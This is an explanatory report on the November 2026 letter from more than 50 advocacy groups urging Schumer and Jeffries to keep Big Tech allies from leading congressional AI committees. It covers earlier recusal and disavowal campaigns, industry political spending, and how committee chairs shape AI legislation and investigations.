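# The November 2026 letter asking Democratic leaders to keep Big Tech allies from leading AI committees

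## What the letter asked for, and the election that prompted it

On November 5, 2026, two days after the Democratic Party won both houses of the United States Congress, more than 50 civil rights, consumer and technology accountability groups wrote to the party's congressional leaders, Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Hakeem Jeffries. The groups asked them to keep allies of "Big Tech", the largest technology companies, from leading the committees that handle artificial intelligence.

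The letter came between the election and the new session, when the winning party chooses committee chairs and anyone who wants to influence the choice has to speak up. Most bills go through a committee before the full House or Senate votes on them, and the chair largely decides which bills and hearings the committee takes up. Chairs come from the majority party, so when the majority changes, every chair changes too.

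Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that campaigns on technology and corporate power, announced the letter in a press release. Targeted News Service, a Washington service that redistributes press releases, carried only the opening. There Demand Progress framed the request positively, saying Schumer and Jeffries should give key committee roles to "lawmakers committed to enacting strong safeguards on AI". The opening does not list the signers, identify any lawmaker the groups want kept out or specify a committee, so any firmer claim about who signed or whom they had in mind would be a guess. It also does not include the phrase "Big Tech ally", the campaigners' contested label for a lawmaker they consider too close to large technology companies.

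The opening also leaves it unclear whether the groups object to such lawmakers only as chairs or as committee members too. A rule about chairs would affect a handful of senior people, who would keep their seats, votes and right to offer amendments, while a rule about membership would affect many more, including newly elected lawmakers looking for a first assignment.

Whether a lawmaker counts as an ally of Big Tech depends on the test used. One test is commitment to strong safeguards, which concerns what the lawmaker wants to do. Another is closeness to the industry, which concerns whom the lawmaker knows and takes money from. Someone who accepts donations from technology companies but votes for binding rules passes the first test and perhaps fails the second. Someone who takes no such money but sincerely thinks light regulation is best fails the first and passes the second.

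The positive wording is probably easier for a party leader to accept. It is also easier to satisfy, because hardly anyone in Washington now opposes AI safeguards in the abstract, so the force of the request depends on what counts as "strong". *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, called for such standards on the day of the letter and hoped for more attention to consumer protection. Jeffries had already told lawmakers in September to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026).

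Demand Progress's other campaigns give some idea of what it means by the word. In June it joined more than 130 groups in opposing a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Demand Progress's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) describes the bill as a federal ban on state regulation of AI. That is the opponents' description, but the bill does raise the issue of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Since one of the bill's two sponsors is a Democrat, Democrats evidently disagree about this among themselves as well as with Republicans. The sister organization Demand Progress Action also signed a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). That letter called for binding safety standards set by government,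 mandatory independent audits of AI models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. If the November signers meant the same things, they would object to a lawmaker who favors voluntary commitments or broad preemption, whatever the source of that lawmaker's donations. But the November coalition may have had different members or different demands.

Schumer and Jeffries receive many letters like this one. It is separate from the January letter to Jeffries from 12 groups about House Democrats' AI commission, which the Revolving Door Project (2026) posted on its website, and from the agenda that the NAACP, the National Urban League and six other civil rights organizations sent both leaders on December 1. Henderson (2026), in *Civil Rights Agenda*, lists limits on biased AI among the agenda's requests, but voting rights and the reversal of cuts to the social safety net come first.

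### The midterm result and the two leaders

As of December 1, Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those totals did not yet include three of the 435 House seats. A House majority takes 218.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will gain subpoena power, which lets them compel companies and officials to hand over documents or testify. It includes a running list of the technology investigations Democrats have promised, which is already long and covers AI companies, chip exports, data centers, surveillance, and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked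 on election night that his party would have to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. A chair can pursue such an investigation even if no bill on the subject ever passes, so the choice of chairs matters from the first day.

When the groups wrote, Schumer and Jeffries were still minority leaders, each heading the smaller party in his chamber. Jeffries was in line to become Speaker, the presiding officer of the House and its most powerful member. By November 23 his office was calling him Speaker-designate, a title for the majority party's choice for Speaker before the full House votes in January.

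Schumer's position is less certain. He led the Senate majority from 2021 to 2025 and wants to do so again, but a letter from Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, published on November 19, addressed both Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about "the race for Senate Majority Leader" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The leadership was still under debate on November 30, when Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the candidates' approach to AI should be central to that debate. The groups may therefore have sent half of their request to someone who will not be majority leader in January.

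The signers were pressing two leaders whom the organized left already distrusted. In a survey of progressive activists, 72% opposed Schumer as leader and 52% wanted a replacement for Jeffries, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Progressive Organizers Want Schumer and Jeffries Replaced With New Leadership* (2026). Activists have no vote in either leadership contest, and their views are a poor guide to those of Democratic voters in general.

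### AI in the campaign

Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, had become a local grievance in much of the country. Hickenlooper wrote of families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water.

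Several observers took the poll as an instruction to Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, went further, writing that a majority of voters took a stand against the technology industry itself. The poll answer alone cannot support that claim, because it measures how much the issue mattered to voters. A voter who wants more data centers could have given the same answer as one who wants none.

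The winning candidates' platforms are better evidence of direction. *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?* (Ecarma, 2026) describes three of them. Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect from Michigan, ran on a federal moratorium on new data centers, a halt to the release of more advanced AI models until federal rules are in place, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over training further AI. James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after blaming data centers for worsening the cost of living. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, promised a moratorium in her state.

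Even here it is hard to say how much AI mattered. Democrats did extraordinarily well across the country. Hickenlooper counted Kansas, Mississippi and Texas among the states where the party won Senate races for the first time in decades, and in a year like that candidates win on all sorts of platforms. El-Sayed's victory doesn't show whether his position on AI gained him ten points or lost him one. It seems safe to conclude only that Democrats could promise to restrain AI companies, in races where technology billionaires spent heavily against them, and still win. That is enough to help groups trying to persuade party leaders that they can risk distancing themselves from the industry.

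### What the industry spent

American law provides several routes for political money, and the argument over who is an ally of the industry depends on keeping them apart.

A company cannot legally give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but it can set up a corporate PAC (political action committee), which donates money contributed voluntarily by the company's employees and shareholders. An established PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so the usual limit is $10,000 over a campaign. Amazon's PAC gave Jeffries' campaign committee $10,000 last summer, according to Ecarma.

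A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them without limit, mostly on advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The best-known super PAC in this field is Leading the Future (LTF), which AI industry figures fund. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies and opposes LTF, wrote to five House Democrats in April urging them to disavow the super PAC's support. It wrote that LTF had already received over $50 million from people at the top of OpenAI, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

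Disavowal is the natural thing to ask for because a super PAC buys advertisements itself, leaving the candidate no money to return. Candidates can refuse a check from a corporate PAC, but they don't choose whether a super PAC advertises on their behalf. A super PAC's support is therefore evidence of what its funders hope for from a lawmaker, and much weaker evidence of what the lawmaker has done or promised.

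Ecarma puts total spending by the industry's billionaires at more than $800 million nationwide, largely in support of Republicans. The figure comes from one newsletter, *Oligarch Watch*, which is critical of the very rich, as its name suggests, and Ecarma gives no breakdown. The figure is best read as a rough measure of what very rich technology owners spent on the election for any reason. Elon Musk alone spent more than $200 million on the Texas Senate race, and he had many reasons besides AI for wanting Republicans to win. The amount spent to shape AI policy must be smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

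A count of billionaires' spending may leave out what companies gave. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Ecarma reports that Meta gave $10 million last summer to two groups tied to the Democratic leadership in the House and Senate, and the same amount to their Republican counterparts. These "dark money" groups do not have to disclose their donors.

Most of the industry's money went to Republicans, who lost the election. A complaint about Democratic chairs therefore has to rest on the smaller amount that went to Democrats and on relationships that predate this election.

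### Why outside groups doubted the leaders, and what the leaders have said

Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, makes the clearest case for suspicion. She does not discuss the letter, but its signers could use her argument, published on November 23. She writes that both parties have long given way to the industry's money and access, and to its warnings that regulation would harm the economy and national security. Congress held famous hearings after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, which revealed that Facebook had let a political consultancy harvest data on up to 87 million users, but the United States still has no federal privacy law that addresses those harms.

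Her second example involves Schumer directly. In 2023, when he was majority leader, Senate leaders convened the AI Insight Forums, where heads of AI companies met researchers and advocates to advise the Senate. Haven took part in one. The forums led to a 2024 "roadmap" that, she says, mostly advised a range of committees to consider various concerns. Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, instead criticize Schumer for doing much of the work behind closed doors. They wrote to him in June 2023 to object.

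This history only partly supports the groups' worry. Republicans controlled the House in 2023 and 2024, so Schumer could not have passed a Democratic AI law even with a perfect process. Privacy bills have repeatedly stalled over whether federal law should override state law and whether individuals may sue, and industry lobbying is one of several forces in those disputes. But the roadmap helps explain why the letter focuses on committees. Schumer's earlier effort ended by handing AI to the committees, and if the next effort ends the same way, their chairs will decide what comes of it.

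Democrats disagree about how hard to push. Political Wire's *Democrats Debate How Hard to Hit Big Tech* (2026) excerpts an October *Politico* story that reported an "intraparty fault line" over companies that had courted the Trump White House. Some in the party were eager to investigate, while others warned that using the committees' powers too broadly against corporate America would look like retribution. A lawmaker could hold the second view on principle or out of electoral caution, without any tie to the industry.

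No public reply to the letter from Schumer, Jeffries or the technology industry had come to light by early December. Jeffries' other statements about the industry are mixed. Ecarma notes that he opposes a federal moratorium on data centers and has called Silicon Valley "the innovation community". But Jeffries has also said that Congress should protect consumers from the utility costs that data centers cause, and in September he called for "decisive congressional action immediately" on the risks of advanced AI. Ecarma criticizes the September remark because AI executives were asking for much the same thing. On November 23, after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department.

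In his letter of November 19, Hickenlooper asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee on AI, which the Senate would create for that subject alone. He was not replying to the groups, but his suggestion bears on their request because the new committee would also need a chair.

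## Earlier attempts to keep industry allies away from AI policy

Beginning in 2022, various groups asked Schumer to stay out of decisions about technology companies. In January 2026, a dozen of them objected to the people Jeffries had picked to lead his party's work on AI. Republicans also made a similar demand before the November letter.

### Schumer's daughters and the case for recusal

In July 2022, two antitrust bills were awaiting a full Senate vote. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products, and the Open App Markets Act would have forced app store owners to give other companies fair access. Schumer, then majority leader, had not scheduled a vote on either. Fifteen progressive groups, including Demand Progress and the Revolving Door Project, asked him to recuse himself and let his deputy, Dick Durbin, decide when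 the Senate would vote.

*Chuck Schumer should recuse himself from Big Tech votes* (2022), a letter from Fight for the Future and other groups, cites his daughters' jobs at companies that were lobbying hard against the bills in question. Jessica was a registered lobbyist for Amazon, and Alison was a marketing manager at Meta. Schumer had recused himself for a similar reason in 2014, when he stayed out of Congress's consideration of Comcast's bid for Time Warner Cable because his brother was a lawyer on the deal.

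A year later Republicans took up the argument. In August 2023 the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, and the New York Young Republican Club asked Schumer to recuse himself from AI policy altogether. Their letter, published in *The NYYRC Signs Letter Calling for Sen. Schumer’s Recusal* (2023), cites the same daughters and the same Comcast precedent, and treats the failure of the 2022 bills as confirmation of the argument. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer was working on AI legislation himself, with one other Democrat and two Republicans, although Senate leaders usually leave legislation to committees or individual senators.

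Fox News asked Schumer's office for comment but published no reply. Schumer did not step back, and the AI Insight Forums began the next month. The roadmap followed in 2024.

The Comcast merger is a weaker precedent than it looks because it was a single transaction and regulators had the final say. A senator could stay out of it with little consequence, whereas AI comes up in defense, labor and budget bills that a majority leader handles all the time. Both letters also cite Schumer's failure to hold a vote as evidence that his daughters' jobs influenced him, but he said he did not think the bills had enough support to pass. Neither letter includes evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

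Schumer's family ties to the industry became an issue again in September 2026, when OpenAI hired his daughter Jessica to handle government outreach and partnerships in the Northeast, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026). In the Revolving Door Project's *Schumer's Daughter Imperils Potential Landslide* (2026), its director, Jeff Hauser, called the news "incredibly disturbing" and said it undercut the party's campaign against corruption. This time he did not ask Schumer to recuse himself.

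### The complaint about floor votes

Demand Progress (2025) and 12 other groups wrote to Schumer in August 2025 and did not mention his family. They argued that Big Tech tends to lose when lawmakers have to vote in public, so its allies' best hope is that no vote takes place. Their most recent example was a 99–1 Senate vote that July against a ban on state AI regulation. As examples of bills that never reached a Senate floor vote, they cited the two antitrust bills and a privacy bill that the House passed in 2024.

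Leaders mostly schedule votes they expect to win, so a run of lopsided results is little evidence of how the bills they held back would have fared. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate, which a good result in committee doesn't guarantee. But the groups could point out that senators of both parties, including the Republicans Josh Hawley, Chuck Grassley and Lindsey Graham, had insisted in 2022 that there were enough votes. Schumer never held a vote, so nobody knows who was right.

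Schumer had become minority leader and no longer set the Senate's schedule, so the groups asked him only to keep the pattern in mind and help good bills become law.

Their examples are awkward for the November request. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Open App Markets Act by 20 votes to 2 and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 to 6, as the campaigners wanted, but both bills died afterwards. A sympathetic chair can help get a bill through committee, but the majority leader decides whether it gets a floor vote.

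### The House Democratic AI Commission

On December 9, 2025, Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. It is a party policy group, not a committee of Congress, so it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the House floor. According to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025), it would meet throughout 2026 and "develop policy expertise" with the "innovation community", other interested parties and the relevant committees. All House Democrats could take part.

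Jeffries named three co-chairs: Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Ted Lieu of California, who is also vice chair of the House Democratic caucus. Two more served ex officio, because of other posts they held. Zoe Lofgren of California was the ranking member of the Science, Space and Technology Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey held the same position on Energy and Commerce. A ranking member is a committee's senior minority-party member and often becomes its chair when the majority changes. The commission had little power of its own, but Lofgren and Pallone stood to gain considerable power over legislation if Democrats won the House.

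Jeffries said he set it up because Republicans had abandoned a bipartisan task force on AI and people had understandable questions about how the technology would affect their lives. He also wanted American AI companies to keep thriving and Congress to stop "bad actors" from exploiting the technology. His critics would also see a danger in the companies that build AI.

Criticism began the same day, when the investigative outlet Sludge (2025) called the commission's leaders "Big Tech allies" in its headline and ranked them among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the industry, citing their stock holdings, contributions and bills. Three days later, Henry Burke, a researcher at the Revolving Door Project, argued in The American Prospect that the commission's real purpose was reconciliation with the Silicon Valley billionaires who had backed Trump. He expected it to legitimize Republican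 efforts at preemption.

On January 8, 2026, the Revolving Door Project and 11 other groups raised the objection directly with Jeffries in a letter. They criticized Lofgren, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee by name for their records or ties, but not Pallone. Much of the letter is about electoral strategy. The groups thought AI regulation was a winning issue and that these appointments would make it hard for Democrats to campaign on it. Their most specific policy concern was Gottheimer's remark that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". They urged Jeffries to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records" but did not explicitly ask him to remove anyone, so he could have met the request by adding people.

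The letter reached Jeffries on the day of his first meeting with the co-chairs. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), Lieu said the commission wanted to get a federal standard passed, and asked whether the industry would rather have rules from 17 states or from Congress. His comments probably did not reassure people worried about federal preemption of state laws. Foushee pointed to her work on civil rights and antitrust. An anonymous Democratic staffer thought simply condemning data centers was equally risky politically, because the party might look as one-sided as the Republicans.

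Burke's prediction was partly tested in June, when Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer came out against the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, which Demand Progress opposed over preemption. They wrote in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". This is only modest evidence against the idea that the commission would readily accept preemption, because the co-chairs rejected the draft "as it currently stands" and took no position on preemption itself. Lieu added that the statement represented only the commission's view. He said in the Miami Herald that the commission would propose a framework to Jeffries by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year".

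Other groups tried to change the commission's policy rather than its membership. In March the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), all House Democrats, urged it to oppose preemption of state laws and to hear from unions. On July 16 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, sent a longer list of requests with 29 co-signers. They wanted mandatory bias testing with independent audits, privacy protections, a right for individuals to sue, and no preemption. They also wanted Congress to establish disparate impact liability for AI by law, so that people could sue over a system's discriminatory effects without proving intent to discriminate.

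The July signers thanked the commission for engaging with civil society and did not ask anyone to leave it. They included Fight for the Future, which had published the 2022 demand that Schumer recuse himself, and Demand Progress Action. The two positions are consistent, because a group can think a lawmaker is the wrong person for a job and still lobby that lawmaker once the job is filled.

In September, the five Democrats Jeffries had chosen were still in charge of the commission. Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that Jeffries cited the commission that month on ABC's Sunday morning program as his main example of Democratic action on AI and promised an "aggressive framework".

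### Refusing the industry's money

Other efforts appealed directly to candidates instead of party leaders. On March 26, 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York called on politicians, "especially Dems", to pledge not to take AI money, Latin Times (2026) reported. In April, Hawley told the *Financial Times* that his fellow Republicans should refuse help from pro-AI political groups, according to AI Directory.

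The April 15 letter about LTF was more targeted. The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups sent it to five House Democrats whom LTF had endorsed: Yvette Clarke of New York, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and Gottheimer, the only commission leader among them. Several signers were parents' and children's safety groups. The letter argued that LTF wanted preemption, which would strip away state protections for children and consumers. It put at least as much emphasis on party loyalty, describing the donors as Trump's biggest backers. LTF says it opposes only state regulation and wants some federal safeguards.

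Three weeks after the letter, the super PAC LTF endorsed three more Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

Hoyle came closest to disavowing LTF's endorsement. Her spokesperson first told the AI news site Transformer that she had not sought it and did not actively seek support from groups "that do not advance the common good". After Transformer asked LTF for comment, she issued a new statement and then revised it several times. In the last version, she said that LTF was building a broader coalition around regulation and that ignoring the industry would be a mistake. According to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, she would have been the first candidate to publicly distance herself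 from an LTF endorsement if she had kept her first position, so none of the five had done so by then. No later disavowal by any of them is known.

LTF endorsed Hoyle even though they had disagreed on preemption. LTF had supported the White House's attempt to preempt state AI laws, which Hoyle had called a "Big Tech backroom deal". Her spokesperson said the endorsement came after she filled out a questionnaire from a group that LTF funds.

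Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois state House, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he did not want support from a super PAC funded by Meta.

The organizers of a ChatGPT boycott then turned the idea into a standing pledge to reject LTF. More than 50 groups back the campaign, and Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* lists Senator Markey and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York among the signers. These may not be the same groups as the 50 or so behind the November letter, although a Demand Progress adviser endorsed the pledge. A lawmaker like Markey gives up little by signing, because LTF was never likely to help him.

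Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, became the most prominent advocate of refusal. In August he predicted that LTF and its donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose super PAC spends millions in Democratic races. Common Dreams reported that in the same week he introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs for people whom AI puts out of work. Demand Progress Action supported the bill. One of Casar's two partners on it was Foushee, whom the Revolving Door Project had called too friendly to the industry in January. Her work on the bill makes her hard to classify as an industry ally.

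On September 30 the *New York Times* published an internal message from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given LTF $25 million. He wrote that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company and that they had "no plans to donate more at this time". Casar responded that "the pressure is working" and urged all Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money" (Johnson, 2026, *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*).

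He had a point, though the pressure had influenced a donor and hardly affected the Democrats who benefited. The super PACs changed course too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge they thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

Casar's wording also raises the question of which AI money Democrats should refuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival super PAC network that says it favors tighter rules than LTF does. A pledge against LTF would not cover that donation, but a refusal of all AI billionaires' money would. Foushee's primary opponent attacked her for accepting Public First's support, so at least some Democrats already object to AI money from groups other than LTF.

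By October, Guardrails Action had moved from appeals to warning candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

### What the November letter continues, and what is new

No member of Congress is known to have lost a post because of these efforts. Schumer did not recuse himself, and nobody resigned or was removed from the commission's leadership.

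One reason may be that most of the demands needed the cooperation of the person under suspicion. Only Schumer could decide whether to recuse himself, and each of the five House Democrats had to decide whether to offend a super PAC that was helping them. A party leader, however, can withhold an appointment without the lawmaker's agreement. Both the January and November letters take this approach. The November letter also keeps the January letter's policy test, since a commitment to strong safeguards is close to what the January signers meant by good policy records.

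The case for recusal rests on facts that people with opposing politics can check, such as whether a senator's daughter works for Amazon. That is how progressives and Young Republicans came to make the same argument. The November approach gives up this advantage because it depends on a lawmaker's commitment to strong safeguards, which can't be looked up in the same way.

In January the groups complained about appointments Jeffries had already made, and to satisfy them fully he would have had to embarrass colleagues he had just praised in public. In November they wrote before the new Congress had its chairs. By then they had grown from 12 groups to more than 50, and they addressed the leaders of both chambers.

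The stakes are also higher because a committee chair has real power and the commission had almost none. The signers therefore have more to gain, and the lawmakers concerned have much more reason to fight for the position. Jeffries could pick the commission's leaders himself, but senior Democrats who have waited years for a chair, most obviously Lofgren and Pallone, will not see it as his to give away. The January signers objected to Lofgren and did not mention Pallone, while Burke had criticized both, so even the commission's critics had not agreed on which lawmakers to oppose.

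## Which committees handle AI, and what their chairs control

Congress has no permanent committee on AI. An AI bill goes to whichever committee already covers what it would regulate, so bills on chatbots and chip exports go to different committees. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff updated in May 2026, lists 15 House and Senate committees that handle some AI policy. The institute campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, but the list is plain reference material. If anything, it is too short, since it omits House Oversight, which covers the government's own use of AI. That committee held a hearing on the subject in June 2025, recorded in *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The select committee that Senator Hickenlooper's office proposed would work alongside all of these committees.

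Seven committees do most of the work on domestic AI rules:

| Committee | Main share of AI policy | Ranking member, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); electricity for data centers | Frank Pallone, New Jersey |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Civilian research; technical standards and testing | Zoe Lofgren, California |
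| House Judiciary | Copyright and patents, antitrust, the courts | Jamie Raskin, Maryland |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Federal agencies' use of AI; investigations of almost any kind | Robert Garcia, California |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Consumer protection, research and standards together | Maria Cantwell, Washington |
| Senate Judiciary | Privacy, antitrust, copyright and patents | Dick Durbin, Illinois |
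| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Federal purchases of AI; cybersecurity | Gary Peters, Michigan |

Durbin and Peters did not run again in 2026, so their two committees need new Democratic leaders whatever Schumer makes of the letter.

Committee jurisdictions overlap, and the AI bills Democrats are preparing would fall to several committees. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes plans to protect consumers from data centers' electricity costs, require independent tests of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. In the House, electricity costs would mostly fall to Energy and Commerce, and liability to Judiciary. The testing bill could go to Science if it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to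 run the tests, or to Energy and Commerce if it directed the FTC to penalize companies that skipped them.

Sponsors can draft a bill to steer it toward a committee with a friendly chair. That should reassure the signers a little, since a bill may be able to avoid an unsympathetic chair. But the Speaker can refer a House bill to several committees at once, which gives each chair a chance to slow it down.

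### From referral to the floor

The Speaker refers bills to committees in the House, and the presiding officer does so in the Senate. Both normally act on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official whose advice is based on the bill's subject. The chair alone then decides whether the committee takes the bill up. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the chair as having the "primary agenda-setting authority". Most bills are never taken up, and nobody has to vote against them or explain why. A committee can also write its own bill without a referral.

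A committee usually holds a hearing on a subject if its chair is interested. The chair picks the subject, the date and most of the witnesses, although the minority on a House committee can demand one day for its own witnesses. The choice of witnesses affects what ends up in the bill. Members who hear only from company engineers about model testing will get a different idea of what is practical than if they hear from outside evaluators. *House Committee Chairs* (Schneider and Koempel, 2018) notes that a chair also manages a large professional staff. These staff draft the bill's text and deal with companies between hearings.

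At the markup, members go through the bill and vote on amendments. The chair decides when to hold the markup and, in practice, which text members start from, but has only one vote on amendments. The starting text matters because a clause the chair includes stays in unless a majority votes to remove it. Sending the bill to the floor, called reporting it, also takes a majority vote, with more than half of the committee present.

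A chair can therefore block a bill alone but needs votes to advance one. Both chambers' rules let a committee majority call a meeting that the chair refuses to call, but members very rarely do so, presumably because they depend on the chair for hearings on their own bills. Demand Progress asked for chairs committed to enacting safeguards, but the choice of chair more surely affects which bills never get a hearing than whether safeguards are enacted.

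### The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

The best recent example of what a chair can do with a starting text is from May 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and House Energy and Commerce was writing its share of the party's large tax and spending bill. Two days before the markup, the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, released a text that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. The main exceptions were laws that made AI easier to adopt and laws that treated it like any other technology.

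The committee held no hearing on this text before the markup, and one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation a week after it. The markup lasted about 26 hours, with much of the argument about cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and ended in a 30–24 party-line vote. Democrats on the committee opposed the ban but did not have the votes to remove it.

House leaders then put the committee's work into a bill of more than 1,000 pages, which passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The House never voted on the ban separately. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

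In the Senate the bill moved under reconciliation, which lets budget measures pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws does not look much like a budget measure, so Ted Cruz of Texas, the chair of Senate Commerce, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, requiring states that took the money to suspend their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with him. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

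Two chairs had brought a sweeping and unpopular policy to within hours of Senate passage without needing any Democratic votes. It failed because reconciliation allows any senator to force votes on amendments at the end of debate. On an ordinary bill, the majority leader can usually prevent such votes, so the full Senate often has no chance to overrule a committee.

The opposition was also smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to lose. The five-year version might have survived if Blackburn had kept to the deal, though several other Republicans also objected to it.

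Republican leaders revived preemption late in 2025, when they tried to add it to the annual defense bill. The coalition behind the letter ARI published was still resisting it in September 2026. A Democratic chair of Energy and Commerce could keep preemption out of that committee's bills, but the defense bill starts in the Armed Services committees.

### Limits on a chair

Once a committee has reported a bill, its chair mostly loses control of it. In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee, which the Speaker in effect controls, decide when major bills come up and which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, the majority leader largely makes those decisions. The two antitrust bills of 2022 failed at that stage.

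House members can also bypass a chair who holds up a bill. Once the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days, they may file a discharge petition, and if 218 members sign it, the bill can go to the floor without the committee's approval. In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, over the objections of Speaker Mike Johnson, and the bill passed 427 to 1. With at least 259 seats in the new House, Democrats could reach 218 signatures without any Republicans, even if 41 Democrats refused to sign. But signatures are public, and signing means defying a chair of one's own party and usually the Speaker. A petition is realistic for a popular bill that many members care about, but much less realistic for a technical bill about audits.

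Must-pass legislation is a more common way around a committee. Congress passes defense and government funding bills every year, and members attach other measures to them because hardly anyone wants to vote the bills down. The defense bill for 2025 included a requirement for "positive human actions" in the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try the same with AI regulation. Among committee chairs, those of Armed Services or Appropriations would have the most influence over such a provision. Party leaders, who settle the final text, would have even more.

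A standalone AI law would be harder to pass. To reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Claims Journal reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators on top of every Democrat if everyone voted. Mills nevertheless thought legislation was more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

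Without such a crisis, even the most committed chair is unlikely to get strong safeguards into law before Trump's term ends in 2029. Chairs have more freedom to investigate, because investigations don't need the president's signature.

### Subpoenas, and what happens when a company resists

Committees differ on who can issue a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) sets out the rules each committee adopted for the Congress now ending.

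The chairs of all four House committees in the table can issue subpoenas without a vote. The Energy and Commerce chair must first notify the ranking member and, where practicable, consult that member 72 hours ahead. Science has the same rule, but with 24 hours for consultation. The Judiciary chair must share a draft at least a day in advance, except in an emergency. Oversight's rule has no such condition, which gives its chair more freedom to issue subpoenas than the other three have.

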